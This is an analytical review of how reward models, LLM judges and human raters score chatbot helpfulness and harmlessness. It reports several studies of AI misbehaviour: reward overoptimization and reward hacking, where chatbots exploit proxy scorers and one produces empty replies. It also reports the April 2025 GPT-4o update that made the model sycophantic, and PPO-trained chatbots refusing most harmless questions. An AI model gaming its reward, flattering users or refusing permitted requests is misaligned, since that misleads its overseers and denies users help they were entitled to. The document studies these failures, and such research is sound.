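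The study covered only Alpaca-7B, DPO-Full and D2O, which leaves out nearly all of the interesting disagreements between measures. D2O beats DPO-Full on every automatic measure except ArmoRM, where it trails by 0.01. The study supports D2O's lead over DPO-Full, but it can't show how DPO-Full compares with DPO-Semi or where SimPO ranks. A few hundred ratings of DPO-Semi and SimPO would have been more useful for evaluating the measures.

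Two raters with the same training are also a narrow sample, as Duan and colleagues acknowledge. High agreement between them shows that they applied the guidelines consistently, but other readers might have applied them differently.

### GPT-4 and human raters in Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues' Elo scores provide a larger comparison between GPT-4 and people. GPT-4 and the human raters agreed that Beaver-v3 was much better than Alpaca-7B, but disagreed on which quality had improved more. GPT-4's ratings show a slightly larger gain in harmlessness (268.31 points) than in helpfulness (244.91), while the human ratings show a much larger gain in helpfulness (363.86) than in harmlessness (237.98). A team that relied on GPT-4 alone might decide that its chatbot still needed work on helpfulness, even though people saw the larger improvement there.

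The harmlessness figures hold together well. By the human raters' safe-or-unsafe labels, the harmful share fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Suppose that people always prefer a safe reply to an unsafe one and split evenly when both replies are safe or both are unsafe. The expected win rate is then:

0.5 + (0.5308 − 0.0245) / 2 = 75.3%

This holds no matter which prompts the two models fail on. It corresponds to an Elo gain of about 194, compared with 238 from human raters and 268 from GPT-4. Most of the gain in harmlessness therefore comes from replacing unsafe replies with safe ones, and the rest may come from preferences between two safe replies or two unsafe ones. Helpfulness has no such simple label, so there is no similar way to tell whether GPT-4 or the human raters were more accurate.

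Dai and colleagues scored the same four models with their unified reward and cost models, and the scores show the same general trend over training. Replies became less harmful in the first two rounds, then stayed safe and mainly became more helpful in the third. All three methods can detect a change this large, which is much easier than ranking DPO-Full and DPO-Semi.

### Llama 2 and ChatGPT

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chatbot Llama 2-Chat, describes two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness. Meta used the same models to train the chatbot and to track its progress, so it had direct reason to worry about their scores. According to those scores, Llama 2-Chat overtook OpenAI's ChatGPT on both qualities after the third of five rounds of RLHF.

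Meta then used GPT-4 to compare the two chatbots on a validation set of 1,586 safety and 584 helpfulness prompts, randomly swapping the order of the replies. Llama 2-Chat's lead shrank, though its latest version still won more than 60% of the time. Meta had expected the smaller lead, because its reward models might favour a chatbot trained to maximise their scores.

The largest Llama 2-Chat's lead over ChatGPT shrank again when people did the judging. On about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, with three raters for each, it won 36% of comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. That is a win rate of 51.8% if ties count as half a win. The prompts differed from those in the GPT-4 test, and the human figure covers only helpfulness, so the change of judge may not explain some of the drop from 60%.

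GPT-4 may not be neutral either, since OpenAI made both it and ChatGPT. If GPT-4 favored ChatGPT's style, it would have understated Llama 2-Chat's lead, but the human result shows no sign of that.

Meta's reward models had already passed two reasonable checks. In the first, three annotators rated replies on a seven-point scale, and the reward scores followed their ratings well overall. In the second, Meta compared the scores with those of a separate general reward model trained on public data and saw no divergence. A reward model can evidently track human ratings across a broad set of replies and still overstate the lead of a chatbot trained on its scores.

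The raters agreed much less than the two in the D2O study. Their agreement on Gwet's AC2, where 1 is again perfect agreement, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, and was at the lower end for comparisons between evenly matched chatbots, such as Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT.

*Llama 2* also contrasts with the D2O table, where helpfulness scores fell. Meta compared two intermediate versions of its chatbot, one of which had seen adversarial safety prompts during RLHF. That version had better safety scores and nearly the same helpfulness scores. Meta measured helpfulness on a separate list of prompts, whereas Duan and colleagues used one list for both safety and helpfulness. The scorers and chatbots also differ, but the choice of prompts alone could easily determine whether safety training appears to reduce helpfulness.

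### A reversal between a cost model and GPT-4

Two tables from 2025 include newer training methods, though they still use small chatbots. Peng and colleagues compare Safe RLHF and SACPO with their own method, RePO, which penalizes every reply that has a positive cost instead of limiting the average. These are their results for Alpaca-7B:

| Training | Average cost | Safe replies (Beaver cost model) | Safe replies (GPT-4) | GPT-4 wins over Alpaca-7B | GPT-4 losses |
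|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% | 50.78% | 8.72% |
| SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% | 63.17% | 18.22% |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% | 67.64% | 7.95% |

RePO ranks first on every measure. Below it, Safe RLHF gives more safe replies than SACPO according to the Beaver cost model but fewer according to GPT-4, by roughly nine points in each case.

Safe RLHF trains a chatbot to get low scores from a Beaver cost model, while SACPO uses DPO and has no cost model in its training loop. This could bias the cost model's scores in Safe RLHF's favor, although RePO also trained on Beaver scores and GPT-4 still rated it the safest. Peng and colleagues also used different prompts for the two measures. The cost model scored responses to the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, while GPT-4 judged responses to 100 prompts from that set and a collection of other safety prompts. Safe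 RLHF may do worse on unfamiliar prompts, in which case the two measures could both be right.

GPT-4's preference for SACPO depends on how ties are counted. In the table, SACPO has many more wins than Safe RLHF, but also more than twice as many losses. If a tie counts as half a win, the two are almost level, with SACPO at 72.5% and Safe RLHF at 71.0%. If ties are left out, Safe RLHF leads by 85.3% to 77.6%. GPT-4's higher estimate of SACPO's safety does not depend on how ties are counted.

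On Llama 3.2-3B, the cost model and GPT-4 both rank RePO safest, then Safe RLHF, then SACPO, so the reversal doesn't recur. The measures disagree on helpfulness instead. SACPO raised the average Beaver helpfulness score by 2.90 points, compared with 0.16 for RePO, but its GPT-4 win rate against the starting model was the lowest of the three.

### A newer judge and five training methods

Liang and colleagues scored five training methods on three base models, with the unified Beaver scorers, GPT-4o and Perspective API, a Google tool that rates how toxic a text is. Besides Safe RLHF and their own preference vectors, the methods are:

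- Reward Soup, which trains one chatbot for helpfulness and another for harmlessness and then merges their parameters
- BFPO, a form of DPO that uses a single ranking of both qualities
- DPO-safe-first, which considers helpfulness only when both replies in a pair are safe

The results for LLaMA-3.2-3B contain the largest disagreement about helpfulness:

| Method | Helpfulness, Beaver | Helpfulness, GPT-4o | Harmlessness, Beaver | Harmlessness, GPT-4o |
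|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soup | 0.456 | 5.552 | 4.757 | 8.646 |
| Safe RLHF | 0.936 | 5.360 | 5.041 | 7.483 |
| BFPO | 1.010 | 5.243 | −1.582 | 5.662 |
| DPO-safe-first | 0.893 | 5.343 | −0.168 | 6.368 |
| Preference vectors | 1.385 | 5.637 | 3.585 | 7.892 |

Higher is better in all four columns. Preference vectors come first on helpfulness with either scorer. BFPO is second and Reward Soup last by the Beaver score, while GPT-4o reverses the two. GPT-4o's average scores span only 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, so the versions may hardly differ in helpfulness.

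Calculating the rank correlations for all three base models gives a more general picture:

| Base model | Helpfulness, Beaver and GPT-4o | Harmlessness, Beaver and GPT-4o | Harmlessness, Beaver and Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.10 | 0.70 | −0.70 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 1.00 | −0.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Each of these numbers is based on only five methods, so none is reliable by itself. But for every base model, the Beaver scorer and GPT-4o agree more closely on harmlessness than on helpfulness, even though GPT-4o received separate instructions for each quality. This is some evidence that GPT-4 mixing the two qualities wasn't the only cause of the weak helpfulness results in the D2O table.

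Perspective reverses much of the order on the two LLaMA models. Duan and colleagues suggest a likely reason: Perspective mainly detects openly toxic language, so it misses harmful content in polite wording. Courteous instructions for a burglary would probably pass. In the PKU-SafeRLHF data, Perspective flagged 1.61% of replies, while a harm classifier from the Beaver project flagged 40.71%. Perspective's averages in the table by Liang and colleagues also run only from 0.043 to 0.069, which leaves little difference to rank the models by.

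People also ranked the replies of four of the methods. Their order for helpfulness was preference vectors (77.5%), BFPO (52.3%), Reward Soup (38.4%) and Safe RLHF (31.8%). Among these four, GPT-4o ranked BFPO last or next to last on every base model, while the Beaver scorer ranked it second on two of the three. The older reward model was arguably closer to the human ranking here than the newer judge. The human order for harmlessness was quite different: Reward Soup (58.6%), Safe RLHF (55.0%), preference vectors (52.2%) and BFPO (34.1%).

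Liang and colleagues also used GPT-4o to count how often each model refused harmless factual questions. BFPO refused 6.5% of them, preference vectors 10.1%, Reward Soup 18.9% and Safe RLHF 21.2%. People found BFPO and preference vectors, which refused least, the most helpful.

The refusal counts matter most for a variant of preference vectors that used PPO in place of DPO:

| Base model | Training | Helpfulness, Beaver | Harmlessness, Beaver | Harmless questions refused |
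|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | DPO | 1.385 | 3.585 | 16.4% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | PPO | 1.888 | 5.475 | 70.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | DPO | 2.003 | 3.250 | 10.1% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | PPO | 2.474 | 5.926 | 69.8% |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 1.342 | 2.465 | 26.3% |
| Mistral-7B | PPO | 0.317 | 3.110 | 82.5% |

On both LLaMA models, the PPO version scores higher for helpfulness and harmlessness in the Beaver columns, but it refuses about seven in ten harmless questions.

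## What happens to the other measures when a model is trained on one of them

To find out when a score becomes misleading, and whether training on it is the reason, researchers train a chatbot to raise that score and record the other measures during training. A table of scores for finished chatbots doesn't show either of these things.

### Two reward models from one dataset

Anthropic's researchers describe an early test of this kind in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a chatbot to raise the first model's score and used the second model to score the same chatbot's replies. Both scores should rise if the replies improve in ways the labellers wanted, but the second should lag if the chatbot has only learned to exploit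 a quirk of the first model, such as favouring a phrase that happened to be common among the preferred replies in its half of the data.

The researchers found that the reward models became significantly less reliable as training pushed scores much higher. When two replies were ordinary, the difference between their scores predicted well which one people would choose. But the models were less accurate at comparing two high-scoring replies, and those comparisons matter most late in training.

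This test can't detect a mistake that both halves of the data share. In one example, where a user asks how US presidential elections work, the reward models scored a fluent answer with subtle errors much higher than an honest "I don't know". Two reward models trained on the same crowdworkers' choices would probably both give such answers high scores, so their scores would rise together.

### The gold-model experiments

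Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to measure the whole course of this failure, which would have taken a very large number of human labels. So instead of people, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always preferring the one it scored higher. They used these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized a chatbot against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

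They used two optimization methods, reinforcement learning with PPO and best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot generates n replies to a prompt, and the one the proxy scores highest is kept. This doesn't change the chatbot's parameters, but a larger n still selects more strongly for a high proxy score.

To put both methods on one scale, the team used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the optimized chatbot gives every reply the same probability as the original and grows as the probabilities move apart. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

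KL = log(n) − (n − 1) / n

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log(d))

R is the gain in gold score over the original chatbot. α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization pulls it down. The fitted values appear only in plots, so the example below uses made-up ones, α = 1 and β = 0.25, for best-of-n:

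| Replies to choose from (n) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks at d = α / (2β), which is 2 here, or about 147 replies. Beyond that, the gold score falls while the average proxy score keeps rising, which is called overoptimization. The proxy score keeps rising because the best of 60,000 replies can't score lower than the best of the first 147. Anyone who saw only the proxy score would rank the last row of the table first, although its gold score is lower than the one for ten replies.

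Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than a fit to data they already had. The formula for reinforcement learning has a known flaw near the start, where its slope is infinite.

One of the sample questions from Gao and colleagues is a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten replies to choose from, the proxy picked "A sponge", which has a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked a reply about a tornado, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a reply about potholes, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The gold model gave the pothole reply a higher score than the sponge, which most people would call a mistake. Gold scores stand in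 for human judgement and have errors of their own, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't capture the gap between the labels and what people want.

### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Then the share of each point of proxy gain that is real is:

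real share = variance of gold score / (variance of gold score + variance of noise)

If the gold scores have a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.25, the share is 80%. The proxy exaggerates every gain by a quarter, but a higher proxy score still means a higher gold score on average, so two chatbots would stay in the same order. In the experiments, the gold score eventually went down, so noise can't have been the only problem. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to replies unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

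The gold score climbed further before falling when the proxy was larger or trained on more data, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Larger chatbots gained less from optimization but didn't overoptimize more. Many teams penalize the chatbot for moving far from the original, and in these experiments the penalty worked much like stopping training early. At a given distance from the original, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score, though the team warns that this may depend on their settings.

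Retraining the reward model between rounds, as Dai and colleagues did, should help more. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, Gao and colleagues calculate that the final gold score is β × d × log(k) higher than after a single round. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round of reinforcement learning would return the model to its starting gold score by d = 7.4, while three rounds over the same distance would raise the score by about 4.1. The team didn't test this calculation, which assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up.

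Training with DPO doesn't avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold score for DPO and similar methods. The curve used for reinforcement learning also fits these win rates, with half the error of a simple quadratic. Correcting for length in the training objective didn't remove the overoptimization.

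### AlpacaFarm and the fall in human win rates

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people also come to like a chatbot's replies less when it is overoptimized, and whether a simulated judge would detect the decline. The researchers took a LLaMA-7B model fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers and applied several training methods to it twice, once with crowdworkers' choices between replies and once with simulated choices. The simulated choices came from 13 "annotators", each a different combination of OpenAI model and prompt. The researchers also flipped a quarter of these choices at random to imitate human inconsistency.

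Crowdworkers then compared text-davinci-003 with the chatbots trained on human choices, and the simulated annotators, now without the random flips, did the same for the others. The two sets of win rates had a rank correlation of 0.98. The results table lists both win rates for ten models, and only two of the 45 pairs of models are ranked differently. Four of the ten are outside models such as GPT-4 and the untrained LLaMA-7B, most of which are easy to rank. Among the six that the team trained, the correlation is 0.94, with one of the 15 pairs reversed.

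These figures support using the simulator to choose between training methods. They say less about its verdict on a particular chatbot, because the two columns mostly describe different chatbots. A smaller test had people judge chatbots trained on simulated choices:

| Chatbot | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.7% | 44% |
| PPO on the 13 annotators' choices | 46.8% | 43% |
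| PPO on one GPT-4 prompt's choices | – | 50% |
| PPO on human choices | – | 55% |

The chatbot trained with PPO on the simulated annotators' judgments gained ten percentage points when those annotators scored it, but it gained nothing when people scored it. This is the paper's clearest evidence against testing a chatbot with the same judge used to train it.

Dubois and colleagues also tracked the win rate during training. When people provided the preferences for both training and testing, the reward model's score kept rising, but the win rate rose and then fell. The 13 simulated annotators reproduced this pattern. With a single GPT-4 prompt as the annotator, the win rate never fell, and picking the best of 1,024 replies looked much better than PPO. These results strongly disagreed with the human ones.

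That GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%), so measuring its agreement with people did not reveal the problem. Dubois and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 was too consistent. On their measure of how much an annotator's choices vary, GPT-4 scored 0.1 and people scored 0.35. Noisier choices produce a worse reward model, which a chatbot can exploit sooner. Their further tests fit this explanation, since randomly flipping choices seemed enough on its own to bring the fall back. But GPT-4 both made the training choices and judged the results in that experiment, so it may have missed some of the chatbot's flaws because it shared them.

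### Similar accuracy, different outcomes

Teams usually choose a reward model by its ranking accuracy, because checking it by training a chatbot is expensive. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, asked how well accuracy predicts the result of that training. They made ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model by flipping different shares of the training labels. Each took a turn as the gold model while the other nine served as proxies, which gives 90 combinations. For each one, the team calculated how much of the possible improvement the chatbot achieved:

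share achieved = (gold score after training on the proxy − starting gold score) / (gold score after training on the gold model − starting gold score)

If training on the gold model raises the gold score from 0 to 2.0, and training on a proxy raises it from 0 to 1.2, then training on the proxy produces 60% of the gain from training on the gold model.

More accurate proxies generally gave better results. The rank correlation between accuracy and results was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, which changes the chatbot more. But chatbots trained on proxies of similar accuracy could end up with quite different shares. Accuracy on safety prompts, which matters most for harmlessness, had a correlation of only 0.53 with PPO results on those prompts.

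Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy should predict if random noise were the proxy's only fault. They solved their equation numerically, but it simplifies to:

real share = cos²(π × (1 − accuracy))

At an accuracy of 75%, half of each point gained on the proxy would be real, and at 90%, about nine tenths. Some of the measured results were far from this curve. With one gold model, the gold score hardly dropped however hard the team optimized. With another, it fell for nearly every proxy, including some about as accurate as those in the first case. A chatbot can exploit a proxy's errors if they all favour one kind of reply but not if they are scattered, and accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two.

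Some reward model errors may not matter. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) criticizes ranking accuracy for treating every departure from the true reward as harmful, when different errors affect training differently. For example, a reward model loses accuracy if it misranks two replies the chatbot would never write, but the mistake does little damage.

Wen and colleagues trained all ten of their reward models from one base model and varied only the share of flipped labels. Reward models in practice differ in size, data and design, which could make accuracy a better or worse guide.

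### Nine reward models tested by public vote

For *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 replies to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models scored the replies, and the team used each one's scores to build preference pairs and train a separate copy of the chatbot with DPO. Everything else stayed the same. The team then put the nine chatbots, the original model and two other Llama models on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, where users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which.

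The first two number columns below describe the reward models before any training. The first is accuracy, the share of earlier Arena votes that the reward model predicted correctly. The second is the rank correlation between the reward model's ordering of 20 well-known chatbots and the users' ordering.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Ranking of 20 chatbots | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
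| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| *No training* | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

When used for training, four of the nine reward models each produced a chatbot that scored slightly below the starting model, though these differences are within the margin of error. The best result, a gain of 38 points, means an expected win rate of only about 55% against the starting model. ArmoRM, one of the general rewards in Duan and colleagues' table, brought a gain of 11 points, which could be chance.

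Of the nine reward models, Skywork-Gemma-27B ranked the 20 chatbots most accurately but was no use for training. OffsetBias-8B ranked them least accurately, but the chatbot trained with it came fourth. The rank correlation between the two right-hand columns, calculated from the table, is 0.12. A reward model can thus put different chatbots in the right order without being able to pick the better of two replies from the same chatbot, which training requires.

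Accuracy predicted the outcome better, with a correlation of 0.67 by the same calculation, and Frick and colleagues also found it to be the best predictor. With nine models, though, a correlation that high would occur by chance slightly more than one time in twenty. Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the outcome better than its average score. They attribute this to a chatbot's ability to exploit any weak area during training.

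RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena results among these nine strong models. Duan and colleagues had picked ArmoRM for its high RewardBench rank, which this evidence suggests was a poor reason. Smith, Hajishirzi and Lambert (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, report that scores on their harder version of the test correlate highly with results from best-of-n and PPO. But *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) still treats the weak link between reward-model tests and trained chatbots as a problem to explain, and suggests that averaging test results hides wrong scores for individual replies.

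Frick and colleagues removed unsafe prompts from both the training and test data, so their results concern general preference. Nobody has run an equivalent public vote on harmlessness.

### Four judges in *Random Is Hard to Beat*

A newer experiment includes two scorers from Duan and colleagues' table. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained small chatbots with an online form of DPO, in which the chatbot keeps writing new replies and a judge keeps choosing between them. The judges were the DeBERTa reward model, a Beaver model, a newer reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2 and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Besides each chatbot's win rate against its starting version, the team measured its average accuracy on seven standard tests of general ability. These are the results on harmlessness data, averaged over three runs:

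| Judge | Chatbot | Win rate | Change in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7% | −11.54 |
| DeBERTa | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | −5.33 |
| DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9% | −12.35 |
| Beaver | Llama-3.2-3B | 86.3% | −1.25 |
| Beaver | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.2% | +0.02 |
| Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | −9.55 |
| Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1% | +0.20 |
| Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | +1.18 |
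| Skywork | Gemma-2B | 73.6% | +0.30 |
| GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | +0.06 |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | +0.48 |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | +0.33 |

The largest losses varied so much between runs that one collapsed run out of three could account for most of each average. Qwen3-1.7B trained with DeBERTa as the reward model is a more reliable example, because its losses were similar in every run. DeBERTa scored the trained version higher on 98% of prompts, although that version had lost more than five points of general ability.

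Some collapsed chatbots were useless. After training on DeBERTa, one Llama model answered a question about naphthalene with a remark about an election. Under the Beaver judge, Gemma-2B's replies shrank from an average of 206 characters until, by step 500, all 16 sampled replies were empty. By then the Beaver win rate had passed 70%.

Oh and colleagues describe Beaver as a safety signal, but the file they list is the Beaver helpfulness model, not the cost model. An empty reply is safe but unhelpful, so this looks like the kind of failure that Gao and colleagues describe, in which training leads to replies the scorer has never learned to judge.

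The experiment can't show that the judges disagree about any reply, even though the table appears to set DeBERTa and Beaver against Skywork and GPT-5-mini. According to the description of the set-up, the judge that trained a chatbot also produced its win rate, so no chatbot has a score from two judges, although another passage mentions a separate judge for evaluation. Having all four judges score every finished chatbot would have taken little extra work and shown directly whether they disagree.

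The judges lead to different conclusions about the paper's main question, whether it is better to select training pairs by how uncertain the chatbot is or at random. On harmlessness data, selecting by uncertainty gave all three chatbots higher win rates than random selection under Beaver, but lower ones under GPT-5-mini. Many of these gaps are small, and selecting by uncertainty took about 20 times as long, so the team's advice to select at random is sensible.

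A stronger judge is not always safer either. With DeBERTa on helpfulness data, win rates were between 89% and 96%, and test accuracy rose slightly for every chatbot. With Skywork on a general instruction dataset, average accuracy fell by 9 to 10 points for all three chatbots, again with very large differences between runs. Average win rates were only 43% to 53%, so the problem was at least partly visible in Skywork's own scores.

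### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a comparable failure in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, and three days later it began to withdraw it because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI explained the failure in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

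The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also noted that user ratings can favour agreeable replies.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, as did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead because of the good results. The A/B tests may have been a weak safeguard because, like the thumbs ratings, they measured what users liked in the moment. OpenAI didn't publish the scores, so outsiders can't check how much the new signal contributed.

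OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let some users try new versions early and comment on them. It also said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good.

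## How well each measure agrees with human judgement

Researchers compare reward models and LLM judges with "human" labels, but these labels come from different sources. Crowdworkers labelled some of the test pairs and hired postgraduates labelled others. In several well-known tests, GPT-4 supplied the labels, and people checked a small sample of them or none.

### How often people agree with each other

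The agreement rates for Safe RLHF's crowdworkers, 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety, are similar to those on other projects. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, and 72.6% among the people who labelled OpenAI's training data.

A scorer can do better than these rates. Suppose each worker gives the majority's answer 80% of the time. Two workers then agree on 68% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but a scorer that always gives the majority's answer matches any one worker on 80%. The advantage disappears if the workers are unanimous on some pairs and toss a coin on the rest. For independent workers with an agreement rate of a, the best possible accuracy lies somewhere in this range:

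a ≤ best accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

For Safe RLHF, the estimated ceiling on accuracy is 69% to 81% for helpfulness and 67% to 79% for safety. The unified Beaver scorers reached 73.95% and 70.44%, so on labels like these they could have gained at most seven or eight points. An accuracy of 95% on such pairs would suggest a mistake in the test.

### The test in *Elephant in the Room*

In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) complain that most teams use an off-the-shelf reward model without checking it. They tested ten reward models on Anthropic's HH data, which records people's choices between two replies. Two of the ten were DPO-trained chatbots, which can also serve as reward models.

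Before the test, the team used GPT-4 to clean the data. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair four times, and the team kept only the pairs where it chose the same reply at least three times. If that was the reply the person had rejected, the team changed the label to match GPT-4's choice. The team also removed pairs with identical or empty replies and pairs that GPT-4 labelled toxic.

The table gives ranking accuracy for eight of the scorers. The last row, newly calculated from the number of labels GPT-4 reversed, shows the accuracy a scorer would have had if it had reproduced every original human label.

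| Scorer | Harmless | Helpful (base) | Helpful (online) | Helpful (rejection) | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 45.3% | 66.1% | 58.5% | 65.2% | 66.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 73.6% | 71.4% | 64.2% | 69.1% | 72.2% |
| DPO-Pythia-2.8B | 50.7% | 34.5% | 42.2% | 50.4% | 54.1% |
| DPO-LLaMA-7B | 57.2% | 40.4% | 54.2% | 61.3% | 67.7% |
| Beaver-7B | 61.8% | 25.4% | 65.7% | 62.1% | 46.3% |
| Ziya-7B | 70.5% | 70.0% | 60.2% | 70.1% | 70.2% |
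| Starling-7B | 75.8% | 79.5% | 64.8% | 69.4% | 78.2% |
| Starling-34B | 77.3% | 80.5% | 74.0% | 79.4% | 80.2% |
| *Original human labels* | 62.2% | 76.0% | 54.9% | 68.1% | 71.6% |

The table measures agreement with GPT-4, and both Starling models score higher than the human labels on all five sets. This may be partly because GPT-4 corrected some careless human choices. But no person relabelled the pairs, so the table doesn't show which disagreements are corrections and which are differences in preference. The Starling models probably had an advantage, because their developers trained them on feedback from AI rather than from people.

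GPT-4 reversed 485 of the 1,284 harmlessness labels that remained after cleaning, or 38%. The instruction probably caused some of these reversals, because it told GPT-4 to value helpfulness and harmlessness equally, even on the set that Anthropic had collected to measure harm. A safer reply could therefore lose for being less useful. The person's preferred reply also came first in all four comparisons, so any preference for one position would have pushed all four votes the same way.

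The cleaning also removed 903 of the 2,307 harmlessness pairs (39%) as toxic. A harm scorer often has to rank two bad replies, and the cleaned set contains few such cases.

Liu and colleagues also have better evidence that people prefer chatbots trained on more accurate reward models. They trained Alpaca-7B with PPO on four of the reward models, and three postgraduates compared the resulting chatbots' replies with the preferred replies in the data. With ties counted as half a win, the chatbot trained on Beaver won 63% of comparisons, Ziya's won 68%, Pythia-6.9B's 86% and Starling-7B's 89%. The four reward models' accuracies on the mixed set follow the same order. The reward scores during training were no guide to the win rates, since Beaver gave its chatbot the highest average score and Starling gave its chatbot the lowest.

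Two rankings of four models will match by chance one time in 24, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. The postgraduates also worked fast. Liu and colleagues expected an average of 20 seconds per annotation.

### Which Beaver model was it?

Beaver-7B, the scorer used for two columns of Duan and colleagues' table, appears to perform very poorly. It ranked 61.84% of the harmlessness pairs correctly but only 25.39% of the first helpfulness set. However, Liu and colleagues don't specify whether they used the Beaver helpfulness model or the cost model. If they used the cost model, they would have had to reverse the sign of its scores, because a higher cost means a worse reply, and they don't mention doing so.

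The results are inconclusive. The scorer preferred the less harmful reply and often rejected the more helpful one, as we would expect of the cost model with its sign correctly reversed. But it scored 65.66% and 62.13% on the other two helpfulness sets, which doesn't fit that explanation.

Liu and colleagues also list scores from *RewardBench* (2024), a public test in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected reply. Beaver-7B scores 87.4% on ordinary chat and 29.6% on safety. This looks like the helpfulness model, which gives higher scores to full answers, even when the request is dangerous. A single model whose scores are read in the same direction is unlikely to produce both these results and the earlier ones. The two sets of results may come from different Beaver models, or the team may have made an error in feeding in the text.

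An accuracy of 25% is suspicious because random guessing would get about 50%, and on 2,245 pairs it would rarely be off by more than two points. Reversing all of Beaver's preferences would give 74.61%, which is better than Ziya. So the score does seem to be correlated with helpfulness, but negatively. Until someone repeats the test, names the model and states whether higher scores mean more helpful responses, this result is weak evidence against the Beaver scores in other papers.

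### The cost model's zero and human safety grades

Agreement with human judgement was much better in a test on the Beaver project's own data. Ji and colleagues asked annotators to grade the safety of question-and-answer pairs, where a grade of 3 or lower meant unsafe, and compared the grades with a cost model's scores. The typical cost crossed zero between grades 3 and 4, matching the annotators' boundary.

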